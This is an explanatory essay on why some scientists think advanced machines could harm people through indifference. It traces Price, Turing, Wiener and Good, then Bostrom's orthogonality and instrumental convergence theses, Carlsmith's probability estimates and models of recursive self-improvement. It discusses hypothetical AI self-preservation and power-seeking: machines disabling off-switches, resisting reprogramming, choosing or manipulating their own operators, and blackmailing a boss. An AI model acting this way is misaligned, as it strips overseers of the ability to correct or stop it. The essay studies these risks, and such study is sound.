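# Why some scientists take seriously the possibility that machines could outgrow human interests

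## The claim and where it came from

In November 2012 Huw Price, a professor of philosophy at the University of Cambridge, said that people might one day find themselves in the power of "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". He was announcing a plan for a research centre on threats to human survival, together with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped to found Skype. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) reported the remark for the Associated Press. Scientists had occasionally raised the same possibility since the early 1950s, that a machine much more capable than people could do them great harm simply by pursuing an aim that took no account of them.

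By "machines" Price meant something far more advanced than the computers of 2012. He thought it reasonable to predict that intelligence would escape the limits of biology in this century or the next, and that people would then no longer be the most intelligent things on the planet. "Not malicious" distinguishes the idea from the murderous computers of science fiction, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. "Interests" is a loose word, because it suggests a creature with wishes. Price explained more plainly that trouble would start when computers began to direct resources toward their own goals at the expense of things people care about. "Don't include us" describes an omission, which Price illustrated with gorillas in the University of Cambridge's announcement. He said gorillas are going extinct because people arrange the environment to suit themselves, not because people are hostile to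 them.

The comparison with gorillas shows that indifference can be enough to destroy a weaker party. It is less useful for judging how likely that is with machines, because the builders of a machine can test it first or choose not to build it, whereas gorillas had no such control over people. Much of the later argument is about how much use the builders could make of those options.

In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Price (2013) argued that human intelligence is a product of biological accident, limited by the need for a brain to fit through a birth canal and run on something like 1,000 calories a day. That intelligence accounts for human dominance over other species, and it has stayed roughly constant for thousands of years. He thought technology was likely to get round the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by producing machines of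 comparable ability. Humans would then no longer be the only ones with the advantage they have always relied on.

Critics mostly dispute the last step, and Price had two answers for them. Brains are physical objects, so engineers could in principle work out what they do and copy it. And anyone who thinks machines will stall at some level, such as that of a fish or an early mammal, should be able to name the next thing that evolution achieved and machines could not. He granted that biology might already have hit some ceiling, or that the task might be beyond human engineers for the foreseeable future. He also hadn't seen a strong case for the pessimism of Tallinn, who on the day they met rated his chance of dying in an AI accident as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer. Price concluded, more modestly, that there were no compelling grounds for confidence that people would come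 through such a change reasonably well, and he thought this was a reason to investigate. That kind of argument can justify a research centre, but it can't establish how likely a bad outcome is.

### What the claim needs

Price's sentence describes a real danger only if some machine can shape the world more effectively than people can and its goals take no account of people. On the first condition, Price advised asking what intelligence does rather than what it is. Control over the environment is what matters, and a machine could surpass people at that while remaining hopeless at philosophy. People in the field worried about "dumb optimizers", and Price's example was an automated furniture factory that raises its output by taking over resources people need to live.

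None of this requires the machine to be conscious. The statistician I. J. Good had addressed that objection half a century earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he pointed out that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, whether or not it feels anything.

The claim also doesn't require robots at first, because a machine could begin by giving advice that people choose to follow. Good considered the obvious safeguard, switching off the power, in a 1970 paper quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writings that Luke Muehlhauser posted to the forum Less Wrong under that screen name. Good wrote that a very capable machine could recommend its own operators, suggest generous pay for them and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots.

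The claim is not tied to a date. In 1962, Good guessed that his machines would arrive in 1978. He was wrong, but this left most of his reasoning intact because little of it depended on the year. The lack of a date also makes the claim harder to test. A forecast for this century or the next can hardly fail within the forecaster's lifetime, so anyone who wants to test the claim needs another kind of evidence.

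### Turing, Wiener and Good

The English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule the world, and proposed destroying them all. Alan Turing, who had worked out the principles of the general-purpose computer before any existed, took up the prediction nearly ninety years later. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester, he supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He reasoned that, once built, they would probably soon overtake human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not explain why a machine that thinks better than people would also govern them, rather than simply go on answering their questions.

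In another broadcast that year, Turing made a point that bears more directly on Price's claim. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) compares the talks that five British computing pioneers gave that May and June. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist, assured listeners that a computer carries out its instructions blindly, and cited the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's maxim that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a working machine carries out its orders, but said that the people who give the orders do not necessarily know what they are doing or what will follow.

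Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that human supervision of fast machines may fail even when the machines are no cleverer than their makers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with existing checkers programs that adjusted their strategy from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had written them. Wiener argued that a person can intervene only after understanding what is going wrong, and if the machine acts faster than anyone can follow, that understanding comes after the damage is done. He compared the supervisor to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he receives no signals about where his limbs are.

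How much damage a fast machine does depends on the goal its owners gave it. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. His military example is a machine that learns strategy from war games because it can't practice in a real push-button war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may choose a strategy that wins under those rules but destroys the country. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

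Wiener thus supplied a condition that Price assumes. A machine with a bad goal is a nuisance if its owner can stop it, but a danger if the owner can't stop it or does so too late. In Wiener's examples, the obstacles to stopping the machine are speed and poor information, and his bottle factory does nothing to prevent its owner from switching it off. Ten years later, Good's remarks on the power supply concerned a machine that acts to keep its owner from switching it off.

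Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, also had an argument about how large the gap in ability might become. In his 1962 chapter, he wrote that the main problem was to produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that going on to build one with the potential of a human baby would be largely a matter of money, and that one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and more economical successor.

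The famous version of the argument appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published in the series *Advances in Computers* (the 2012 Cambridge announcement mistakenly places it in *New Scientist*). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage usually leave out that condition, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat observes in *Why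 a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

The opening steps are hard to fault, because Good defined the machine as better than people at everything, which includes designing machines. The explosion also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the one before, by some agreed measure, then after fifty generations the machines are more than a hundred times better than the first. But if each gain is half the size of the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never reaches 22 per cent.

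Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) acknowledged in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that better machines would speed up research, but that the easiest improvements would come first. They still expected rapid growth, partly because there might be plenty of spare hardware to run many copies of the software once somebody had written it. Good's definition cannot settle which effect would be stronger, and only experience with machines that improve machines could.

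Good began as an optimist, and his 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat found that Good later changed his mind. In a short autobiography written for an award in 1998, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines' takeover.

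### Why few scientists took it up

The argument for an intelligence explosion had been in print for nearly half a century when Price made his announcement, but few scientists had pursued it. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline has thirteen entries between 1863 and 1993. Four begin with a play or a work of fiction, from Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* of 1921 to Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* of 1977, and three more cover Good's work. Muehlhauser calls the list incomplete, and it omits Wiener, so it is only a rough guide to who was thinking about the subject.

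Part of the explanation is that the computing pioneers were trying to calm the public. Jones finds that speakers in the 1951 broadcasts repeatedly assured listeners that the work was not leading to "electronic brains", and Turing said in his own talk that most scientists probably regarded such descriptions as a newspaper stunt. The field's own forecasts then proved wrong, including Good's predicted date of 1978. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the forecasts made for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, a founding event of AI research, as perhaps the most infamous underestimates of the difficulty. And because no machine came anywhere near human ability, interested scientists had little to experiment on and could add hardly anything but more arguments.

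Reputation probably mattered as well. Price told Hui that people tended to treat the subject as a "flakey concern". He thought that if the risk was real, keeping the subject out of respectable science made the risk worse.

In 1970 Good proposed an association to consider ultraintelligent machines, and looked forward to a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Muehlhauser's timeline lists no such association, but it does include the extropians mailing list of 1991, whose subscribers agreed to keep their early discussions private. Small organisations followed, including the Singularity Institute in San Francisco. Writing for the institute, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued, much as Price did two years later, that human survival takes scarce resources and that machines may have other uses for them. They also said their institute was too small to do all the research the problem required.

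### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can, from keeping a company's accounts to planning a chemistry experiment. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, as chess programs already are at chess. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is essentially the same idea. A language model is a system that learns to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Given "the capital of France is", for example, it produces "Paris". Engineers then usually train the model further to follow instructions. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on a language model.

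An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. A modern version of Wiener's factory might be run by a program that buys sand, sets the furnaces and signs contracts to make as many bottles as it can. Making as many bottles as possible is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Getting sand and money are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it make bottles. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

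The factory's owner wanted profit, but the program pursues bottles. Misalignment is this difference between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want it to pursue. If the owner notices the mistake but no one can correct the program or shut it down, the result is a loss of control.

Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. It need not involve any deaths. People might live comfortably while machines made every important decision and no election could change that. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of equally permanent and severe damage to humanity's prospects. The risk of a disease that killed everyone would qualify, but not the risk of a war from which civilisation recovered. Price used the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks to the species from human technology, which excludes asteroids and volcanoes.

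People have since offered several kinds of evidence for and against Price's claim. Theoretical arguments can establish whether the conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether engineers will ever build machines that fit them. Testimony from scientists shows what informed people believe and why, and surveys show how common those beliefs are in the field and what odds its members give. Experiments can show whether existing AI systems act against their makers' wishes in conditions designed to test for it, and incidents show whether anything similar happens outside such tests. Opinion polls and government responses address a different question, how societies react to such a warning while experts still disagree about it.

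## The argument that a machine's goals could leave people out

Price's remark about machines whose interests don't include people is the conclusion of an argument that needs four premises:

1. Machines can become better than people at controlling the world.
2. A machine's ability does not settle what its goals are.
3. The goal that people give a machine, or that it learns, may leave out things they value.
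4. A much more capable party can ruin a weaker one without being hostile to it.

A reader who accepts all four premises should also accept that a capable machine could do people great harm without anyone intending it. The premises don't establish how likely that is, and some are much better supported than others.

### Machines can surpass people

In January 2013 Price summarized his case in three claims: human intelligence is a biological accident, it is still essential to people because it more or less makes them who they are, and technology will probably get past the limits of human intelligence. He compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji, where people have lived for hundreds of generations, and thought engineers might soon change the peak's height or build higher ones elsewhere.

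He gave doubters two replies. The first, which he called the "blow to the head", was that researchers can study the brain and in principle copy it. In the second, the "blow from below", he challenged doubters to name something biology did that no machine could do.

The blow to the head shows that matter can do what a human mind does, since the brain already does it. As Price admitted, it doesn't show that anything could do better. The best evidence that something could is how tightly biology constrains the brain's hardware. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith pointed out that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer chip can run about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerves at some hundreds of metres a second, and along optical cables about a million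 times faster. These figures compare components rather than minds, and even the chip in a pocket calculator switches faster than a neuron. Still, they make it hard to believe that evolution happened to reach the highest level of intelligence physics allows.

A weaker reply to doubters is that they can't name the barrier. A doubter may be right that a barrier exists without being able to name it, just as an engineer may know that a design keeps failing without knowing why.

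Carlsmith's version of the premise requires only that a machine outdo the best people at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine beats people at everything. Price likewise measured ability by control over the environment. To an imagined critic who objected to the word "control", he answered that machines already drive cars. This control is modest, since a passenger picks the destination.

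### Whether it takes an intelligence explosion

In announcing Price's centre, the University of Cambridge suggested that the critical point might come when computers match people at writing programs and developing their own technology. This is Good's intelligence explosion. For decades nobody could measure whether one was beginning, because machines did hardly any AI research. By 2026 they did enough for a group led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to attempt an estimate.

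Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or in computing power. Progress speeds up on its own only if the help that researchers get from better systems outgrows the difficulty of finding further improvements. In their model this happens when

r × e × c > 1.

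Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a system needs less computing to reach the same capability. The proportional gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability is e, and c is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and research effort were both tripling each year, so r is about 1. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI derives from many different tests. On this index, c is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The condition therefore holds if e exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

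Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from the company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that such tools sped engineers up at all. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which equals a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points. They think the engineers very likely overestimated, in which case the true gain per point is lower. They concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

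They also found signs that it is getting stronger. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is also sensitive to the estimate of efficiency growth. The tripling is a 2024 estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent they calculated. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold, but the companies haven't published the spending figures needed to calculate by how much.

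I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In the model, it may not follow even if machines do all the research, because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short. Suppose a system uses half its computing for a process that machines are good at improving and half for one they can't improve. Reducing the computing needed for the first half to nothing only doubles the system's efficiency, and then progress stalls. Progress might also be rapid in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but slow in fields where results are harder to check.

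The first premise does not require an intelligence explosion, because machines could also overtake people gradually, through ordinary research and investment. Carlsmith argued that if systems with bad goals came to run most of the world's science and industry, people would be in a weak position no matter how slowly it had happened. An explosion would matter mainly because it would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes.

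### Ability does not settle goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", and he argued that such skill can serve any goal. If he is right, people can't rely on a very intelligent machine to see that covering the world in furniture factories is foolish.

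Bostrom thought people find it hard to accept that a machine's goals could leave them out because all the intelligent beings they know are so alike. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but their brains were nearly identical. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, since it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom believed it would be easier to build a machine with such a goal than one with a human-like set of values.

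One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and then act on them. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never lead anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still pursue a goal such as counting grains of sand. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom also gave arguments that don't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate action by themselves, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or an extremely intelligent machine might never form them. A machine might also work so differently from a human mind that it had nothing recognisable as beliefs and desires.

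Bostrom also borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replied that the man might still be an excellent planner, which is all that the thesis requires for intelligence.

The orthogonality thesis has caveats. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. An agent might also have reason to change its own goals. If potential trading partners can inspect its goals, for example, it may do better by adopting the goal of keeping its promises. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore distinguishes a strong reading of the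 thesis from a weak one. Counterexamples that depend on the machine's surroundings refute the strong reading but not the weak one.

Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible in principle. He did not claim that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked, or that they would choose badly. Intelligence and decent goals could still go together in nearly every machine that people actually build, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it doesn't show that bad behaviour is likely.

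The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its proponents say that superintelligent machines threaten people, they mean general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. If general intelligence includes the capacity to reflect on one's goals and revise them, then a machine clever enough to be dangerous might also be able to drop a senseless goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that each premise requires only instrumental intelligence.

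That reply seems right about the logic. A machine that is better than people at research, strategy and persuasion is dangerous whether or not it evaluates its goal. A machine that did so would still need a standard for judging the goal senseless, and it might not have one. Perhaps nobody can build a machine with such broad skill at achieving goals without also making it tend to evaluate them, but that is a guess about engineering.

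Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel offers a reason to think that intelligence can't be fully separated from values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that an agent with no sense of what matters would face more possibilities than it could consider. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, too many for any computer to examine. Animals avoid this problem because they evolved values, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, that direct their attention to what is relevant.

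Heylighen is right that a capable agent needs some way to tell promising options from hopeless ones, but the values that make it effective can be about its own task. Chess programs, for example, score positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and anyone's welfare plays no part in the score.

### A goal can leave out what people value

The owners of Price's furniture factory want farmland and drinking water as well as furniture, but they may not think to tell the machine so. King Midas made a similar omission when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold, forgetting that he would want to eat. Heylighen argues that such omissions are hard to avoid because people rely on many of their values without knowing it. Even someone who listed 24 criteria for a good purchase could not say exactly how much weight each should have.

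In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a grimmer case, which David Thorstad quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since somebody dies of it every 3.5 seconds, but they don't tell it to get consent for its experiments. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because trials on everybody are the fastest way to find a cure.

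A machine can also learn a goal other than the one its designers intended. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned during training to open chests with keys. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

An invented illustration, far simpler than any real system, shows how much an omission can cost. A machine divides 100 units of land between a factory and people. It gives F units to the factory, leaves 100 − F for homes and farms, and picks the F that makes

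√F + w√(100 − F)

as large as possible. The number w is the weight that people's land has in the machine's goal. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of land adds less than the one before, which gives the machine some reason to share. At the best division, shifting a little land in either direction gains nothing. This requires 1/√F = w/√(100 − F), and so F = 100/(1 + w²).

If w is 1, people keep 50 units. If w is 0.1, they keep about 1, and if w is 0, they keep none. For small weights, people's land shrinks with the square of the weight, so halving w removes about three quarters of it. When w is 0, nothing in the machine's goal counts against taking the last unit of farmland, so it does so even though the factory's score rises only from 9.95 to 10.

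By the same arithmetic, small errors do little harm. With w at 0.9, people keep about 45 units and might hardly notice the loss. Thorstad makes a similar point with a system that values green tea slightly too much, which is misaligned, strictly speaking, but gives nobody reason to fear it. To justify alarm, somebody has to show that machines are likely to give people's interests very little weight, and neither Russell's story nor the formula shows this.

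The illustration also assumes that the machine controls all the land. An owner could instead limit it to 40 units, leaving people at least 60 whatever the value of w. That works if the machine obeys and the owner remembers to write similar rules for water, air and everything else people need.

### What language models have learned

Language models mostly don't take instructions as literally as Russell's machine does. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on the grounds that the purpose was to save lives and end suffering, which the instruction hadn't mentioned.

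Heylighen argues that language models pick up people's values along with their knowledge. A model learns which words are likely to follow which, and its training text was written by people who mostly said things their readers would find acceptable. Given the opening "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to continue with "morally wrong" than with "a type of motor sport". He therefore concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such systems. He adds that they have no drive to survive or dominate, since their goals come from their users.

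The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from being motivated by it. A successful con artist understands very well what his victims care about. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose aim is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but it will not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "good".

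The reply shows only that Thorstad's test can't settle whether language models care about the values they describe, because a model that merely predicted what a decent person would say might give the same answer. Heylighen thinks the training text is highly unlikely to include criminal plans, but novels and court reports often contain them, and a system that has learned to continue any kind of text can continue a villain's speech as well as a judge's. It also doesn't help much that a model's goals come from its users, because the owner of the furniture factory is one of those users.

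Heylighen concedes much of this. He accepts that a system trying to help a user who is about to lose his job might search for incriminating material to blackmail the boss, and that people can get around the safeguards companies build in. He argues that better training will make such failures increasingly rare, and that the remaining problem is getting systems to apply the values they have learned.

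The two sides disagree less about the third premise than they seem to. When programmers had to write a goal as a formula, the machine lacked anything they forgot to include. A language model contains usable information about most of what they would forget, which makes the disaster Russell describes less likely. Its makers still have to ensure that it acts on that information when doing so gets in the way of the task. Experiments that have found misaligned behaviour in trained models are better evidence of whether it will than a model's answers to questions about right and wrong.

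### Ruin without hostility

Price's comparison with gorillas supports the fourth premise, and it is hard to dispute that indifference can be enough to cause harm. But people who repeat the comparison often take it to show, more broadly, that the more intelligent species always ends up controlling the fate of the less intelligent one.

Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Intelligence also may not be the best explanation of human dominance, since a single person without education or tools would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of what people can do comes from culture and technology built up over generations. Machines could presumably use these too, so the objection doesn't show that machines are safe, but it suggests that a machine would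 need more than high intelligence to gain control.

Price himself mentioned that rats and cockroaches have done well out of human success, as have the bacteria in people's guts. Each species' fate depended on whether the world people made for themselves happened to suit it. If machines came to run things, people might be lucky in the same way, or might remain useful to the machines as gut bacteria are to people. Bostrom warned against counting on usefulness, because a machine that treats people well only as a means to its goal will stop when it finds a better means.

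Carlsmith argues that many rival machines could leave humanity in the position chimpanzees are in now. Chimpanzees are at the mercy of billions of people who compete and quarrel with one another, even though no single person rules them. The common picture of the danger, in which a single machine rules the world, is therefore too narrow.

### Carlsmith's odds

The four premises support the claim that a machine's goals could leave people out. To estimate how likely this was, Carlsmith wrote a longer argument about what would happen by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it. He gave each of its six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

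| By 2070 | Probability, if the premises above are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power is good for | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
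| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. He gave the third premise 40 per cent because he doubted that faulty systems would look attractive for long, since he expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the faults. He also gave the fifth 40 per cent, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control, and he expected governments and companies to react to disasters on the way. He was not sure they would react well enough. With climate change, for example, emissions continued even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to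 form a consensus in the 1980s.

Multiplying the six probabilities is valid because each one is the chance that a claim is true if all the claims before it are true. The weakness is that the result depends heavily on the estimates used. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the answer to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to less than 2. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave results from about 1 per cent to about 40, and he admitted that his central figure moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

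He also described some likely biases. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If power-seeking machines had already done a trillion dollars of damage, engineers would evidently have failed to fix the problem and governments would have failed to contain it, so the fifth premise deserves a higher probability than it seemed to in 2021. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so splitting the argument into more steps can lower the final probability. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone built such systems out of curiosity, with no strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking machines,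 if the six numbers are right. On the other hand, Carlsmith noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it, which may have pushed his numbers up.

The method helps show where people disagree. Someone who thinks 5 per cent is absurdly low or high can say which row of the table is wrong, which they couldn't do with a bare forecast. The method also helps explain changes of mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Faster progress in AI can't fully explain the increase, because even if the first two premises were certain, his other four numbers would give just under 10 per cent. He must have become more pessimistic about what happens after people build the systems, or given more weight to routes outside the six premises.

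Those later steps depend heavily on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with different goals would tend to seek power as a means of achieving them. Thorstad thinks nobody has established a strong enough version of this claim.

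## Whether machines with different goals would all seek power

Instrumental convergence goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because a chess player that stays on and has more computing power wins more games.

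*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists six "drives" that Omohundro expected in any advanced system. The system would try to improve itself, reason well, keep its goal unchanged, avoid counterfeit signs of success, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro described the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open whether designers could counteract them.

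Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He claimed that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might resist. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though most have good reason to, since the trouble from not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

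If the orthogonality thesis is right, people can infer little about a machine's final goal from its intelligence. They could still predict some of its behaviour if instrumental convergence holds, and Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence for his premises about power-seeking machines.

### Five goals that would help with almost anything

Bostrom named five shared goals: survival, keeping the same final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The reasons for them are easiest to see in a machine with no ordinary ambitions, such as one whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

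The machine can calculate more digits tomorrow if it still exists. It therefore has a reason to protect itself, even if its designers placed no value on its survival. This reason is weaker for software than for a person, because a program can copy itself exactly, and losing one copy may matter little if another will continue the work.

If somebody reprograms the machine to write poetry, it will stop calculating, so it also has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thought keeping its goals was in a sense more fundamental to an agent than survival, but he allowed for exceptions. Storing a rarely needed part of a goal may take more resources than it is worth. An agent may also have a goal about its own goals, as people do when they decide to have a child and expect to love the child for its own sake.

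Better reasoning and more information would help the machine choose faster methods. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, connects this to I. J. Good's proof that free information never leaves a rational agent worse off on average, because the agent can always ignore it. In practice, though, information takes time and effort, and some agents are better off with less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

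A machine built to calculate digits could produce more of them from the same materials if it had better technology, and more resources would give it more computers. Even a modest goal might not limit the resources a machine would use. Bostrom described a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use extra resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the machine has no reason to stop unless it has something better to do or its goal counts some effect of the checking as a loss.

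Bostrom attached conditions to the last example, as he did to the others. A machine that can't get resources easily may do better without them, and one that arrives late may find that its rivals already hold them all. His most dramatic case, in which a machine colonises the universe to serve its goal, assumes very advanced technology and no serious opponents. He admitted that nobody fully understood how other superintelligent agents would change the reasoning.

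### Fetching the coffee

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects that machines have no built-in drive to survive. People and other animals have one because evolution favoured ancestors that stayed alive. Machines did not evolve this way, so LeCun sees no reason to expect them to fight for their existence unless somebody designs them to.

Stuart Russell replies that a machine told to fetch coffee cannot do so once somebody has switched it off. The task therefore gives the machine a reason to stay on, whether or not it has a survival instinct. LeCun can be right that machines lack such an instinct and still be wrong about what they would do.

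Suppose a machine sent to fetch coffee has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off before it delivers the coffee, but can disable the switch first. Disabling it raises the chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent. If delivering the coffee is the machine's only goal, it will disable the switch. If it also counts a disabled switch as a loss worth more than a tenth of a cup of coffee, it will leave the switch alone. Russell's argument therefore shows that the machine has a reason to avoid shutdown, but not that this reason outweighs whatever other goals its designers have given it.

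A designer who adds such a penalty has to consider more than the switch. Clark points out that a machine with a fixed goal gains from anything that makes people less likely to override it. It could remove those people, make itself indispensable to them, influence their decisions, or do what they ask. Even a machine that aimed at human welfare would have a reason to manage the people in charge of it, because this need not harm anyone. If its goal adds up the welfare of billions of people, any harm to the few who can press the switch hardly affects the total. Clark concedes that having this incentive doesn't determine what the machine will do, since it would still have to compare the drawbacks of each method, and obedience may have the fewest.

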